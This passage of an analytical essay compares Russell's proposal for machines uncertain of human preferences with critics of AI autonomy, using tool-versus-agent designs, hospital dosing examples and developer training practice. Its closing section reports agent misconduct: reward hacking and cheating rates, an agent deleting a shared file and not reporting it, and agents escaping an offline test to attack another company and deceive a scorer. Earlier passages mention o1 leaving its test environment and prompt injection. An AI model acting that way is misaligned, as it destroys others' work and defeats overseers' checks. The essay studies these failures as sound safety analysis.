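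These advantages are real, but Gwern uses "action" broadly, much as Russell uses "agent". Gwern counts a neural network's choice of which part of a photograph to process as an action, and nobody is worried about that. AlphaGo's practice games took place inside a computer. A developer could let a program choose its own experiments in a simulation and then release a version that only gives advice. Gwern also offers a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools, since an agent can always choose only to answer questions. That may be true of performance, but as a claim about safety it assumes what is in dispute, because people would be relying on the agent to make that choice.

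Large language models acquired much of their general ability by predicting a fixed body of text, which is how a tool would learn. But Gwern became more worried after seeing how well GPT-3, a 2020 model trained this way, could imitate agents.

After training a model to make predictions, developers usually train it further by rewarding good results. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the advocacy site If Anyone Builds It, argues that this further training makes models more driven whether or not engineers intend it. Its example is o1, an OpenAI model that got out of its test environment to fix some broken tests. This is decent evidence that rewarding a model for finishing hard tasks encourages initiative. It is much weaker evidence about how a model trained only to make accurate predictions would behave.

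### Many services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks people can get everything they would want from a general agent without building one. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a large collection of AI services, each of which performs a bounded task with limited time and resources. A bounded task can still require broad knowledge. For example, a good translation system has to contain a lot of information about the world, even though it only produces translations.

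If people need a service that doesn't exist, they use other services to develop it. The collection of services could then be as general as any single agent. It could also improve very quickly, since AI research is a set of separate tasks, such as designing chips and looking for better training methods.

In Drexler's example of an engineering design system, one component discusses with the client what to build, and another turns the conversation into technical specifications. The core repeatedly proposes, simulates and scores designs. Further checks screen the best-scoring designs before anyone builds them. No component has the job of improving itself or of bringing about some state of the world. Engineers can test each part separately and use independent systems to look for faults in its work.

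An AI that can only give advice could still do harm by manipulating its client. Drexler proposes changing what developers optimize. Suppose a plan is worth 10 to a client who follows it, and an honest description persuades the client 40% of the time, while a misleading one succeeds 90% of the time.

| What developers optimize | Score for honest advice | Score for misleading advice |
|---|---|---|
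| The result | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| The result, given that the client accepts | 10 | 10 |

In the second row, the adviser neither gains nor loses by misleading the client, so developers would still have to train for accuracy separately. And if several companies sell advice, customers may choose whichever adviser they find most appealing, which would bring back the incentive to mislead. Drexler acknowledges this and compares it to news stories that spread whether or not they are true.

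Drexler also acknowledges that agents could reappear. He sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Services that feed into each other might together behave like an agent that nobody designed. For example, a retailer that connects a sales-forecasting service to others that set prices and write advertisements might end up with a system that pursues revenue in ways no one chose. Someone could also use the services to build an open-ended agent deliberately, more easily than before. Drexler thinks general agents will probably arrive unless people actively prevent them, but he claims that nobody will need them.

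On competition, Drexler separates tactical decisions from strategic ones. He expects people to hand over control of missile guidance and financial trading, where a slow decision loses. Strategic decisions leave time to think, and a system that can make excellent decisions can equally well suggest excellent options. Even a fast response can be planned slowly, as in American nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades and which still provides for immediate retaliation. So Drexler would expect leaders to keep their authority over strategy, because handing it over would give up a lot of control for very little speed.

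### A machine that only estimates probabilities

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would go further and remove goals from the most capable part of the system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. A world model generates possible explanations of the data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate the probability of an answer to a question.

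They think a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the ability to act, and goals, meaning that it prefers some outcomes to others. Their system would keep the intelligence, limit its actions to reporting probabilities, and have no goals. Accurate prediction doesn't require any. Suppose an event has probability p, the program reports q, and training rewards it with the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happened. Its expected score is

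p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)

which is highest when q equals p. If p is 0.7, reporting 0.7 scores −0.61 and reporting 0.9 scores −0.76, using natural logarithms. Shading the answer in either direction only lowers the score.

The system would also treat text differently than a chatbot does. If a web page contains the sentence X, the training data would record that someone wrote X, and the system would estimate separately whether X is true. It could then learn how salespeople talk about cars without adopting their opinions or manner. To help with research, it could identify the experiment most likely to distinguish between competing theories, and people would carry it out.

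A pure predictor can still affect the world, because people react to forecasts. Suppose a bank will fail if enough depositors panic. If the system forecasts a 90% chance of failure, they panic and the chance really is 90%. If it forecasts 5%, they stay calm and the chance is 5%. Both forecasts would be accurate, so accuracy can't determine which one the system gives. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what the probability would be if nobody ever saw the answer. That leaves a single correct forecast, but it may be wrong once the bank's customers have read it. A second copy of the system would therefore assess whether releasing the answer could do harm.

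The easier way to bring agency back takes only a few lines of code. A user could repeatedly ask what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, have other software do it, and include the results in the next question. Every answer might be honest, and the predictor would keep no memory between questions, but the loop as a whole would have a memory and a goal. Bengio and colleagues raise this problem and propose using another copy of the system as a guardrail to block harmful answers. This works if whoever builds the loop leaves the guardrail in place. They accept that laws and treaties would have to deal with people who remove it.

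In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues presented a formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They require that training never reward a prediction for its consequences, and they prove that, under certain assumptions, such training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions to get past its own guardrail. They argue that such predictors are extremely rare among all possible ones and that nothing in the training favors them.

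The proof depends on that rarity, which they argue for but haven't measured in a working system. It also depends on a method for labeling text, and so far they have specified only what that method must achieve. The proof doesn't cover misuse or mistakes caused by too little data.

The 2026 design also allows agents. Ordinary code that people can inspect would supply whatever agency a task needs, and the predictor would check each action first. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent proposing to deploy a software patch. Suppose the predictor estimates the chance of serious harm at 0.1% if the agent does nothing and 0.2% if it installs the patch. The odds of harm roughly double, so if the limit is a 50% increase, the system rejects the patch. This design gives up the aim of a world without agents for the more modest one of agents whose goals are written where people can read them,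 which is probably easier to achieve in a competitive market.

### How much control to hand over

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, don't ask for non-agents at all. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank systems by how much of a program's behavior the AI model decides. An email assistant could be built at any of their five levels:

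| Level | What the model decides | An email assistant at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does | Summarizes a message |
| Router | Which of two or more fixed paths to follow | Sorts a message into a folder |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what details | Fills in and sends a meeting invitation |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and when to stop | Works through the inbox until it is empty |
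| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Writes its own program to manage the inbox |

At the fourth level, people still decide which functions exist, while at the top level the system is in control. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to stop short of the top level, because a system that can write and run any code could override the people in charge of it.

They reached this view by collecting statements about agents from product pages, surveys and news stories, and asking how each benefit and risk changes from one level to the next. Inaccuracy becomes a bigger risk over many steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of completing 20 steps without an error. Security also gets harder, since an agent could follow instructions in a stranger's message, such as to forward confidential files. Their survey relies on reasoning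 and doesn't measure how often these risks occur.

The levels describe who controls the program, not how much damage it can do. An assistant at the third level that can make bank transfers may be more dangerous than one at the fifth that writes code on a sealed computer. Mitchell and colleagues partly allow for this when they define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", though their table leaves out the qualification. A coding assistant that tests its own work has to write and run code, so without the qualification the proposal would rule out a very common product. The qualification may keep such an assistant below the top level if it runs on a sealed computer.

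A tool can also gradually become more agentic. A multi-step agent is limited to the functions its developers provide, but that limit has no effect if one of the functions runs any command the model generates. The scale also treats human control as decreasing when autonomy increases, an assumption Shneiderman spent years arguing against.

### What companies chose and what they needed

By 2026, companies were using agents in driving, medicine and research, which seems to support Gwern's argument. Some of these tasks required an agent, but for others a tool would have worked and people preferred an agent.

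Waymo's driverless taxis have to act to be useful. A navigation app can tell drivers where to turn, but passengers who want to be driven need something that turns the wheel and reacts within a second. Drexler would call this tactical control. People still made the strategic decision about where the cars could go, as when California banned them from freeways.

Diagnosis is different because, although Microsoft's MAI-DxO worked alone, its output is a diagnosis that a doctor could read and ignore. The AI agents that Vaccaro and her colleagues used to find studies and extract numbers could likewise have proposed each entry for a person to accept. That would have been slower, perhaps too slow for an analysis that is meant to keep growing.

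Nolla Health's acne pilot in Utah comes closest to a controlled comparison of a tool and an agent. While a physician approves each prescription in advance, the system is a tool in Karnofsky's sense. In the later stages it issues prescriptions itself, though the calculation doesn't have to change. Karnofsky anticipated this kind of transition in 2012, when he suggested letting a tool skip particular human reviews, at least for collecting data, once experience had shown that those steps worked. The company and the state chose to make the system an agent, although the technology didn't require it.

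The pressure to remove human approval depends on how much that approval costs. Suppose an ordinary visit takes a doctor 15 minutes and approving an AI's recommendation takes one, so the tool already saves 14 minutes per patient. If a doctor's time costs $180 an hour, a rival that drops the approval saves another $3 per patient. That could decide who wins the market for a cheap cream, but it would hardly matter for a $5,000 treatment, and a state could remove the advantage by requiring every competitor to keep the approval.

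Drexler seems to have been less successful at predicting what companies would want. He expected weak practical incentives to build general agents, yet OpenAI has made building them its mission, and *If Anyone Builds It* is surely right that companies are building agents because customers ask for them. Agents sell, but we don't know whether the same customers could have gotten most of the value from narrower services, because few companies have tried to find out.

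The $3 also has to pay for a real check, and a doctor who approves 60 prescriptions an hour may soon stop reading them closely. Making the human step cheaper helps a tool compete with an agent, but it also makes it less likely that anyone is still checking.

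## Where do the two critiques agree, and where do they conflict?

Russell and the critics of autonomy have seldom argued with each other directly, and when they did, they did not fully address each other's points. As a result, their disagreement can look larger than it is on some questions and smaller on others.

### What they have said about each other

In 2020, Shneiderman cited Russell among the researchers who want computers to emulate people. This misstates Russell's definition of AI, which is based on rational action. Russell also rejects a single scale of intelligence for comparing machines with people. A search engine remembers very well but can't plan, and a chess program plans very well but can't remember, so he doesn't expect AI to overtake people at a single moment. Shneiderman also starts from the belief that people and computers are different, and he wants designers to exploit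 the differences.

Part of Shneiderman's criticism still applies to Russell, who bases his goal for machines on what people can do. Russell defines general-purpose AI as systems that can quickly learn to perform well at any task that people, or groups of people, perform well. He imagines everyone having an organization of software agents and robots that could design bridges, cook dinner for a hundred guests, run elections or teach children to read. Such a machine could replace a teacher without resembling one, so Shneiderman's criticism is stronger as an objection to replacing people than to imitating them.

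Lanier and Russell had a more direct exchange in 2014 on the website Edge. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier imagined a small, cheap drone that could kill people and that anyone could make on a 3-D printer. Teenagers or terrorists might send out swarms of them, or an AI might. Lanier thought it hardly mattered which, because the harm comes from the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world. He argued that society has to stop such drones from spreading in either case. He saw talk of autonomous algorithms as a way for people in technology to avoid that political problem, and he added that no algorithm was yet good enough to run such an attack.

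Russell began his reply with the example of Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" on September 11, 1933, the day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell took this as a reason not to rely on experts who say something is impossible. The rest of his reply was an early version of his case against fixed objectives, which doesn't depend on machines becoming conscious or evil. He added that the internet would connect a capable machine to billions of screens and most of the world's infrastructure.

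Russell's point about the internet answers Lanier well. People can control actuators that are rare and easy to recognize, such as killer drones, but it is much harder to control an ordinary network connection that every hospital and bank needs. Lanier also argued that a random process could do the same damage as an AI, but a random process won't look for a way around attempts to stop it. Still, his advice is useful because limiting what a machine can reach reduces the harm whether the fault lies with the machine or its owner. Russell didn't respond to Lanier's other complaint, about who gets paid.

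### One hospital, four designs

The differences are easier to see in a single case. A hospital system manages medication for a patient in pain after surgery. A higher dose of morphine would relieve the pain but make her drowsy. Shneiderman has described a pump for this situation, while the other three rows show how more general principles would apply.

| Design | What is optimized | Who decides | If the system and the doctor disagree | What failure looks like |
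|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | A fixed score, such as low reported pain and a short stay | The system, within its designers' rules | The doctor stands in the way of a higher score, unless the score rewards obedience | The score improves, but the patient is too drowsy to talk to her family |
| Russell's reform | The patient's preferences, which the system has to learn | The system acts when it is fairly sure and asks when it isn't | The doctor's refusal is evidence, usually strong enough to stop the system | The system is confident and wrong about what the patient wants or how reliable the doctor is |
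| Shneiderman's human-centered design | Pain relief within fixed safety limits | The patient asks for a dose, the system chooses its size, and staff supervise | The doctor's decision stands, and the system records it | Staff watching hundreds of pumps miss a fault, or no longer have the skill to take over |
| Jordan's infrastructure | The welfare of patients across many hospitals | Doctors and patients, using shared records | The network shows where its advice came from and compares outcomes across many such cases | Hospitals withhold records, or payments reward the wrong treatment |

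Russell and Shneiderman differ most over the doctor's refusal. Suppose 70% of patients mainly want relief, and a higher dose is worth +4 to them. The other 30% would rather stay alert, and for them it is worth −6. Giving everyone the higher dose is then worth, on average,

0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1

The doctor refuses the higher dose for 90% of the patients who want to stay alert but, out of caution, also for 60% of those who want relief. After a refusal, a machine using Bayes' rule would put the probability that this patient wants to stay alert at

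(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.39

The higher dose is still worth about 0.1 to her on average, so the machine would do best to give it anyway. If the doctor refused only half of the patients who want relief, the dose would be worth about −0.4 and the machine would accept the refusal, so its obedience depends on how often it estimates the doctor refuses such patients.

In Shneiderman's design, the refusal stands whatever the system calculates. Following this overcautious doctor is worth 0.94 on average, 0.06 less per patient than giving everyone the higher dose. That seems a small loss for protection against a machine that has misjudged its doctors. But asking the patient what she wants is worth 2.8, so in this example consulting her matters much more than who has the last word. Russell's machine has a reason to ask her, and Shneiderman's pump already lets her request a dose.

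Neither design would necessarily catch a mistake in the medical data. Suppose the hospital's dosing rule came from a study that used older pumps, which delivered 10% less than they displayed. On an accurate new pump, every dose would be about 11% too strong. Even if the machine had learned exactly what the patient wants and the doctor had complete control, both would be relying on a bad rule. This is the same problem as in the ultrasound example, and Jordan's network would address it by recording which equipment produced the data.

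Jordan adds that, other things being equal, a doctor who relies on figures several years old should be less sure of a conclusion than one with fresh figures. In 2025 he thought large language models were far worse than people at this kind of judgment, and he didn't expect anyone to be able to trust them with high-stakes decisions until researchers made improving it a priority. Microsoft's diagnostic results show that AI can be more accurate than generalist doctors on simulated cases, but not whether it can detect when its data are out of date. However, Jordan's approach doesn't specify whether the doctor or the network should prevail when they disagree about a patient.

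### A misaligned machine or a powerful owner?

Russell thinks the main danger is a very capable machine with the wrong objective. Lanier, Weyl and their co-authors worry more about the people who own the machines. Each side recognizes the other's problem to some extent. Russell warns that corporations, elites or countries may hoard general-purpose AI and its benefits. He also compares a machine that molds people's preferences to propaganda that makes people easier for existing powers to govern.

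A remedy for one danger can make the other worse. A machine that reliably serves its owner makes the owner more powerful. If a company buys one of Russell's machines to schedule its 1,000 workers, and the designers count only the company's preferences, the machine could defer perfectly to the managers while treating the workers badly. Russell's principles refer to human preferences in general, so he would want the workers to count too. But he lists how to weigh different people's interests as an unsolved problem, and the company is paying for the machine.

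Spreading control more widely won't help if the machines that people control have badly written objectives, and it gives more people the chance to release a dangerous machine. Russell is pessimistic about preventing this. He imagines a "Dr. Evil" who removes the safeguards, and he compares the problem to malware, which nobody has managed to eliminate. He notes that in the novels *Erewhon* and *Dune*, people respond to the danger by banning intelligent machines altogether. He hopes for something less drastic, but effective enforcement would probably need an authority that could inspect what other people build. People who fear centralization have good reason to be wary of such an authority.

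The choice depends largely on how much damage one badly designed machine could do. If the damage would be limited, a society with many independent developers could learn from the failure and recover. If a single failure could be catastrophic, some central enforcement seems hard to avoid, and the debate would then be about who controls the enforcers.

### Does inferring what people want respect their choices?

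Jordan writes that in the systems he wants to build, human goals are "to be understood and respected, not designed". Russell could agree, but the two differ over how a system should learn what those goals are. Jordan looks to markets, where people make offers, turn down bad ones and get something in return for what they reveal. Russell's machine infers people's goals from whatever they do, including things they do without meaning to communicate.

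Markets can also make some guesses about what people want unnecessary. Someone who forages for fruit can't be sure of finding any on a given day. Once a produce market exists, Jordan points out, they can count on fruit being available and perhaps open a pastry shop. Nobody has to infer that they want to become a baker. But this works only for people who have something to trade, and a patient in a hospital bed may not be in a position to bargain.

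Inferring preferences also has a problem that Lanier described in 2014, when he argued that recommendation systems can't distinguish measuring people's tastes from manipulating them. Suppose viewers like thrillers and comedies equally, but 70% of the time they choose whatever a film service recommends. If the service recommends thrillers, 70% of their choices will be thrillers, and it may infer that they prefer thrillers and recommend more. Lanier said such a system would need an "observatory" for collecting data on people its recommendations hadn't influenced.

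Russell's machine could in principle correct for this, because it models how people behave when it is present. But it has to learn that people follow 70% of its recommendations, which it can do only by varying them or sometimes making none. That is easy enough with films, but much harder if people have grown up with these systems, since there may be nobody left to compare them with. Russell accepts that preferences change and asks whether a machine should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two, but he doesn't have an answer.

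Shneiderman wants interfaces that let users "form, express, and revise intent". People often work out what they want in the course of choosing, and a machine that acts on a correct guess can still leave them out of that process. Russell can reply that wanting to choose for oneself is also a preference, so a good machine would learn it and let the person choose. This is a fair reply, but it means that the machine decides when people get to decide. Few people would mind that with a thermostat, though they might mind a great deal with a career or a course of cancer treatment.

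### Who is responsible?

Shneiderman argues that people are responsible for what machines do, and that good records allow others to hold them accountable. Russell says less about individual mistakes. In *If We Succeed*, he mainly discusses standards for the whole industry, which he expects companies to support early because one bad failure could damage all of them. His example is phone apps, which already have to meet software standards that a machine can check.

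Blame is harder to assign when a machine acts on inferred preferences. If a doctor sets a limit of 10 milligrams and the pump delivers 12, the log shows a fault in the pump. But if the pump gave a higher dose because it estimated a 61% chance that the patient wanted relief, and she didn't, the log would show a reasonable decision that nobody ordered and that had a bad result.

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, distinguishes a mandate from ownership, which helps with some of these cases. A mandate is permission to act on behalf of a person or organization, who can withdraw it. Ownership means keeping the system running and being able to shut it down. The two can belong to different parties. For example, a hospital might hold the mandate for a medication system that a software company owns and operates. The hospital would answer for what the system does under its mandate.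 If the hospital withdrew the mandate, the software might still be running but would have no authority to treat anybody.

Shneiderman could accept this arrangement, and it would fit Russell's machines too. It doesn't fully deal with cases where a company sells a bad model of patients' preferences to a hospital that had no way of knowing the model was bad. A court would still have to decide how much each of them should have checked.

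### Is general-purpose AI worth wanting?

Russell expects general-purpose AI to do much more for people than a set of specialized systems could. To estimate its value, he supposes that AI could give everyone on Earth a respectable standard of living, which he takes, somewhat arbitrarily, to be that of someone at the 88th percentile in the United States. World output would have to rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year, an increase of $674 trillion. The present value of receiving that amount every year forever, with a discount rate of 5%, is

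$674 trillion / 0.05 ≈ $13,500 trillion

or $13.5 quadrillion. If the change took 20 years to phase in, it would be worth $6.8 quadrillion.

The calculation is sound, but it measures the value of ending poverty, and Russell credits all of that value to general-purpose AI. It leaves out the cost of getting there, any risk of disaster on the way, and distribution, since Russell sets aside "politics and economics" when he describes everyone having these machines. He assumes no revolutionary new technology beyond the AI itself, only that the AI would use existing technology better and on a larger scale. Jordan could say that getting existing technology to people is exactly the kind of problem he works on. The world already knows how to make clean water and antibiotics, but many people go without them because of prices, incentives and bad institutions.

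Jordan doesn't think general intelligence is a useful goal. He finds the term vague, and in a May 2026 podcast interview he argued that talk about it was a harmful distraction for young researchers (Machine Learning Street Talk, *Intelligence is collective, not artificial*, 2026). He may be right about what young researchers should aim for, but that doesn't help anyone deal with companies that are building very capable agents anyway. Someone who wished that nobody would build such agents could still want Russell's reform as a precaution.

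Russell was fairly cautious about timing. In 2022, he endorsed computer scientist John McCarthy's 1977 guess that success would take between five and 500 years, and he thought more data and computing power would not be enough. He also expected researchers to move back from deep learning toward systems built on logic and probability. Large language models have since taken AI much further than he seems to have expected. That progress makes his question about what happens if the field succeeds more urgent, but it doesn't show whether Jordan is right that the gains depend on institutions.

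### Worries they share

Russell and Jordan both want machines to cope with uncertainty, but Russell mostly means uncertainty about what people want, while Jordan means gaps in data and people who know things they would rather not reveal. Jordan defines intelligence partly as knowing how to act on partial knowledge and deal with others who also have only partial knowledge. An assistance game is a small example of this, with one person, one machine and no reason for either to lie.

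Russell also shares Shneiderman's fear that people will lose their abilities. He describes a future in which machines run civilization and people become "lotus eaters", too weak to manage without them, as in E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*. He thinks well-designed machines might refuse some tasks so that people have to exert themselves. But because exertion is tiring, he expects people to build machines that are slightly more helpful than they should be. Shneiderman lists the loss of skills among the difficult questions his framework leaves open.

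Shneiderman would address the problem by leaving more of the activity to people, while Russell would rely on the machine to hold back when appropriate. Russell's approach seems harder because people's behavior here is a misleading guide to what they need. Each time a nurse accepts the machine's dose, she adds a little evidence that she likes having it chosen for her, but the machine couldn't learn from that record that the hospital needs nurses who can still calculate a dose themselves.

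The most surprising overlap is between Russell and Jordan. Russell thinks developers should judge an AI system by what happens when people use it, not by how accurate its predictions are. He calls for a theory of "sociotechnical embedding", which would do for AI what city planning does for buildings. Without one, the market would have to sort good systems from bad, and he doubts it could. People may be stuck with a bad system because everyone else uses it, and some of the harm falls on people who never bought it. He cites *Radical Markets*, by Weyl and the legal scholar Eric Posner, in support.

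This is very close to the engineering discipline that Jordan wants, with social welfare as part of the design from the start. Jordan is more enthusiastic about markets, but he too thinks engineers have to design them rather than leave them to develop by themselves. The two differ mainly in priority. Jordan sees this work as most of the job, while Russell gives it one paragraph and then says that his own concern is with general-purpose AI.

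### Could one system satisfy both sides?

A hospital could build the kind of machine Russell proposes into the kind of system Shneiderman proposes. A component that is uncertain about the patient's preferences would estimate what she wants, ask her when the answer matters, and suggest a dose. Separate software with no preference model would enforce the maximum dose. If the doctor refused the suggestion, the component would have to obey, but it could alert the doctor that the patient may want more relief. Shared records would show where the dosing rule came from and how well it had worked elsewhere.

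Shneiderman has little reason to object, since his own pump already uses machine learning to choose doses. Russell would have to give up the idea that an order is only evidence. In the example of the overcautious doctor, doing so loses 0.06 per patient, and he might well accept that loss as long as nobody can verify a machine's model of human preferences.

Each part would also limit the harm when the other fails. A fixed limit protects the patient if the preference model is wrong. The preference model helps in situations that the people who wrote the limits didn't foresee, where a machine with a fixed objective might exploit the gap. If each failed in one dangerous case out of 100, and the failures were unrelated, both would fail in only one case out of 10,000. But the failures may well be related. If the hospital used the same outdated study to train the model and to set the limit, both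 could be wrong at once. This is a good reason to include Jordan's records as well.

Ferreira proposes something similar for personal assistants. The assistant estimates what its user needs, keeps track of how unsure it is, and decides whether to act, ask, wait or do nothing. In one example, it notices an urgent alert from the user's work, messages about a school event, and a sign that the user hasn't moved for hours. It should raise the work alert first and leave the rest for later, unless the messages are about an injured child. It may do only what its mandate allows, however good its judgment. Ferreira has not tested the theory, so nobody yet knows whether an assistant could judge such things well enough to help more than it annoys.

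Lanier and Weyl would be harder to satisfy. They could reasonably ask who produced the records that trained the preference model, whether those people were paid, and who can change the limits. The hospital could respond by sharing ownership with patients and staff, but the technical design doesn't require this. Jordan might accept the component as one participant among many, since he expects many participants in such systems to be machines. He would probably still object if researchers spent most of their time on the component and left the records to others.

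How they should divide their time depends on how capable the component becomes. For a pump that can only change a dose, the fixed limit provides most of the safety, and the preference model adds a smaller improvement. A system that can also order drugs, rewrite treatment plans and message staff has many more ways to cause harm, and nobody could write a limit for each one in advance. The hospital would then rely much more on the machine to ask before acting.

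## Have developers and lawmakers followed either proposal?

Developers have adopted some of the behavior Russell wanted, such as asking before acting, and some of the human checks Shneiderman wanted. They mostly get this behavior by describing it in writing and training models to produce it, and the training still looks a lot like the standard model. The clearest legal example is the human-oversight duty in the European Union's AI Act, which is much closer to Shneiderman's proposal than to Russell's.

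### How developers train leading models

Companies don't publish their full recipes, but the usual one has three parts.

First, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing. This imitation gives the model most of its general knowledge, including much about what people tend to want.

Second, developers collect judgments about which of two answers to a request is better, either from people or from other AI models that follow written guidelines. A separate network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores match the judgments. In the standard formula, the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

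1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. If A scores one point more than B, judges should prefer it about 73% of the time. Developers then freeze the reward model and use reinforcement learning to make the main model produce answers that score highly.

Third, the model practices on tasks that a computer can check, such as math problems with known answers or programs that must pass tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models that learn through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they answer, try different strategies and recognize their own mistakes.

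### Why a frozen reward is close to the standard model

Practice on checkable tasks follows the standard model almost exactly, since somebody writes a test and the machine learns to pass it. The reward model looks more like Russell's reform because its scores come from human judgments. But it stops learning about people's preferences once developers freeze it, and for Russell, the main difference between the standard model and his own is whether information about preferences keeps reaching the machine at "run-time".

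Suppose 73% of people prefer short answers and 27% prefer long ones. A reward model that can't tell these people apart will give short answers a one-point lead. Nothing in that number indicates that any particular user might belong to the 27%. Developers usually also penalize the main model for moving too far from its earlier behavior. If β is the strength of this penalty and π₀(y) is the probability that the earlier model gave answer y, the best policy gives answer y with a probability proportional to

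π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

If the earlier model wrote short answers half the time and β is 0.25, the new one writes them about 98% of the time. People who like long answers will hardly ever get one unless they ask.

These models can ask users questions, however, which makes the comparison less clear-cut. A good reward model scores an answer in light of the whole conversation, so the main model can learn to adapt to what users tell it, and to ask questions if judges like questions. The main model therefore gets information about the task while it works, but the standard for a good answer stays fixed until developers collect new judgments and train a new version. AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant, was closer to Russell's proposal because it kept explicit probabilities for its user's goal and revised them as the user built.

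### Written rules instead of uncertainty

Much of the behavior Russell hoped for appears in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. In one example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should identify which of its actions depend on a guess about the user's goals, and ask when appropriate. It should take extra care over actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email. It must not make self-preservation or avoiding shutdown a goal of its own, and if two of the most basic rules conflict, it should default to doing nothing. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but the company's *Model Release Notes* mainly mention other subjects, such as conversations with teenagers.

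Russell's machine treats an order as evidence of what a person wants, but OpenAI's models are supposed to follow a chain of command. The company's rules outrank a developer's instructions, which outrank a user's, and instructions on a web page have no authority. The models still infer what people want in some cases. They may set aside an instruction that appears to be a mistake, and context can override the weakest rules. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly permitted swearing.

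Russell and OpenAI also disagree about the machine's ultimate purpose. Russell's first principle makes satisfying human preferences the machine's only objective. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". OpenAI reasons that if its models obeyed only the instructions they judged good for society, the company would be settling moral questions for everyone. It also argues that greater intelligence doesn't determine which trade-offs a model should make between values, so people need written rules that they can argue about. This is closer to Zhi-Xuan and her colleagues' proposal that people negotiate standards for a machine's role than it is to Russell's proposal.

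OpenAI trains its models to follow the document and tests whether they do. The models therefore ask questions because training encouraged them to, not because anyone gave them a probability for each thing a user might want. A model may still learn to estimate what its user wants, since good guesses earn higher scores, but the training doesn't guarantee that it will defer when that estimate is uncertain.

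This approach has one advantage over Russell's. In the off-switch game, a machine has less reason to defer as it becomes surer of what people want, but a model that has simply learned to accept correction has no comparable reason to stop. Its disadvantage is that no theorem covers it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document, partly because training can accidentally teach the wrong behavior and can't cover every situation. A model can also do the right thing in training for the wrong reason, then behave differently in a new situation. This is particularly worrying for shutdown, because developers may not be able to safely rehearse the situations in which obedience matters most.

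The document also borrows from the critics of autonomy. It calls the assistant "fundamentally a tool" and usually avoids the word "agent". In it, OpenAI promises to optimize answers for the user's benefit instead of for revenue or time wasted on the site, which addresses a complaint Russell and Siddarth's group both made about recommendation algorithms. OpenAI also says it doesn't want a few people to control AI. Dozens of its employees have written parts of the text, and public feedback has changed it, but the company approves every version. Weyl and Lanier could fairly object that the people subject to the rules can comment on them but can't vote on them.

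### Agents that cheat

Russell's complaint about badly specified objectives has held up well. Researchers call one common form of it reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the job properly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan on December 1, 2026, measures how often agents do this in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

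| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four models that anyone can download | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

In one run, somebody asked an agent to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. Wilensky's hypothetical example of a program that deletes files to make room on a disk was almost the same.

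The figures are rough. For Claude Opus 5.5, the uncertainty range runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models mean little. But no plausible error could explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Companies can evidently reduce cheating a great deal without adopting assistance games, which weakens the claim that only a new model of AI will do. Even the lowest rate isn't negligible, though. If an agent cheated in 0.8% of its tasks, independently each time, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 tasks would be about 55%:

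1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

Cheating has also spread beyond the tests. Faisal describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, the company where Mitchell and her colleagues had warned against fully autonomous agents. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. No one had to give them a desire to escape, because getting out looked useful for raising their score, much as disabling the off switch does for Russell's coffee robot.

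It is less clear that uncertainty about preferences would have prevented this. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that agents sometimes cheat against instructions even while referring to them in their written reasoning. Such an agent has no obvious need to ask what its user wants, because it has already been told. Russell's reform requires a machine to pursue people's preferences and to be unsure what they are. These failures mostly concern the first requirement, which the theorems about assistance games assume without showing how to train it into a neural network.

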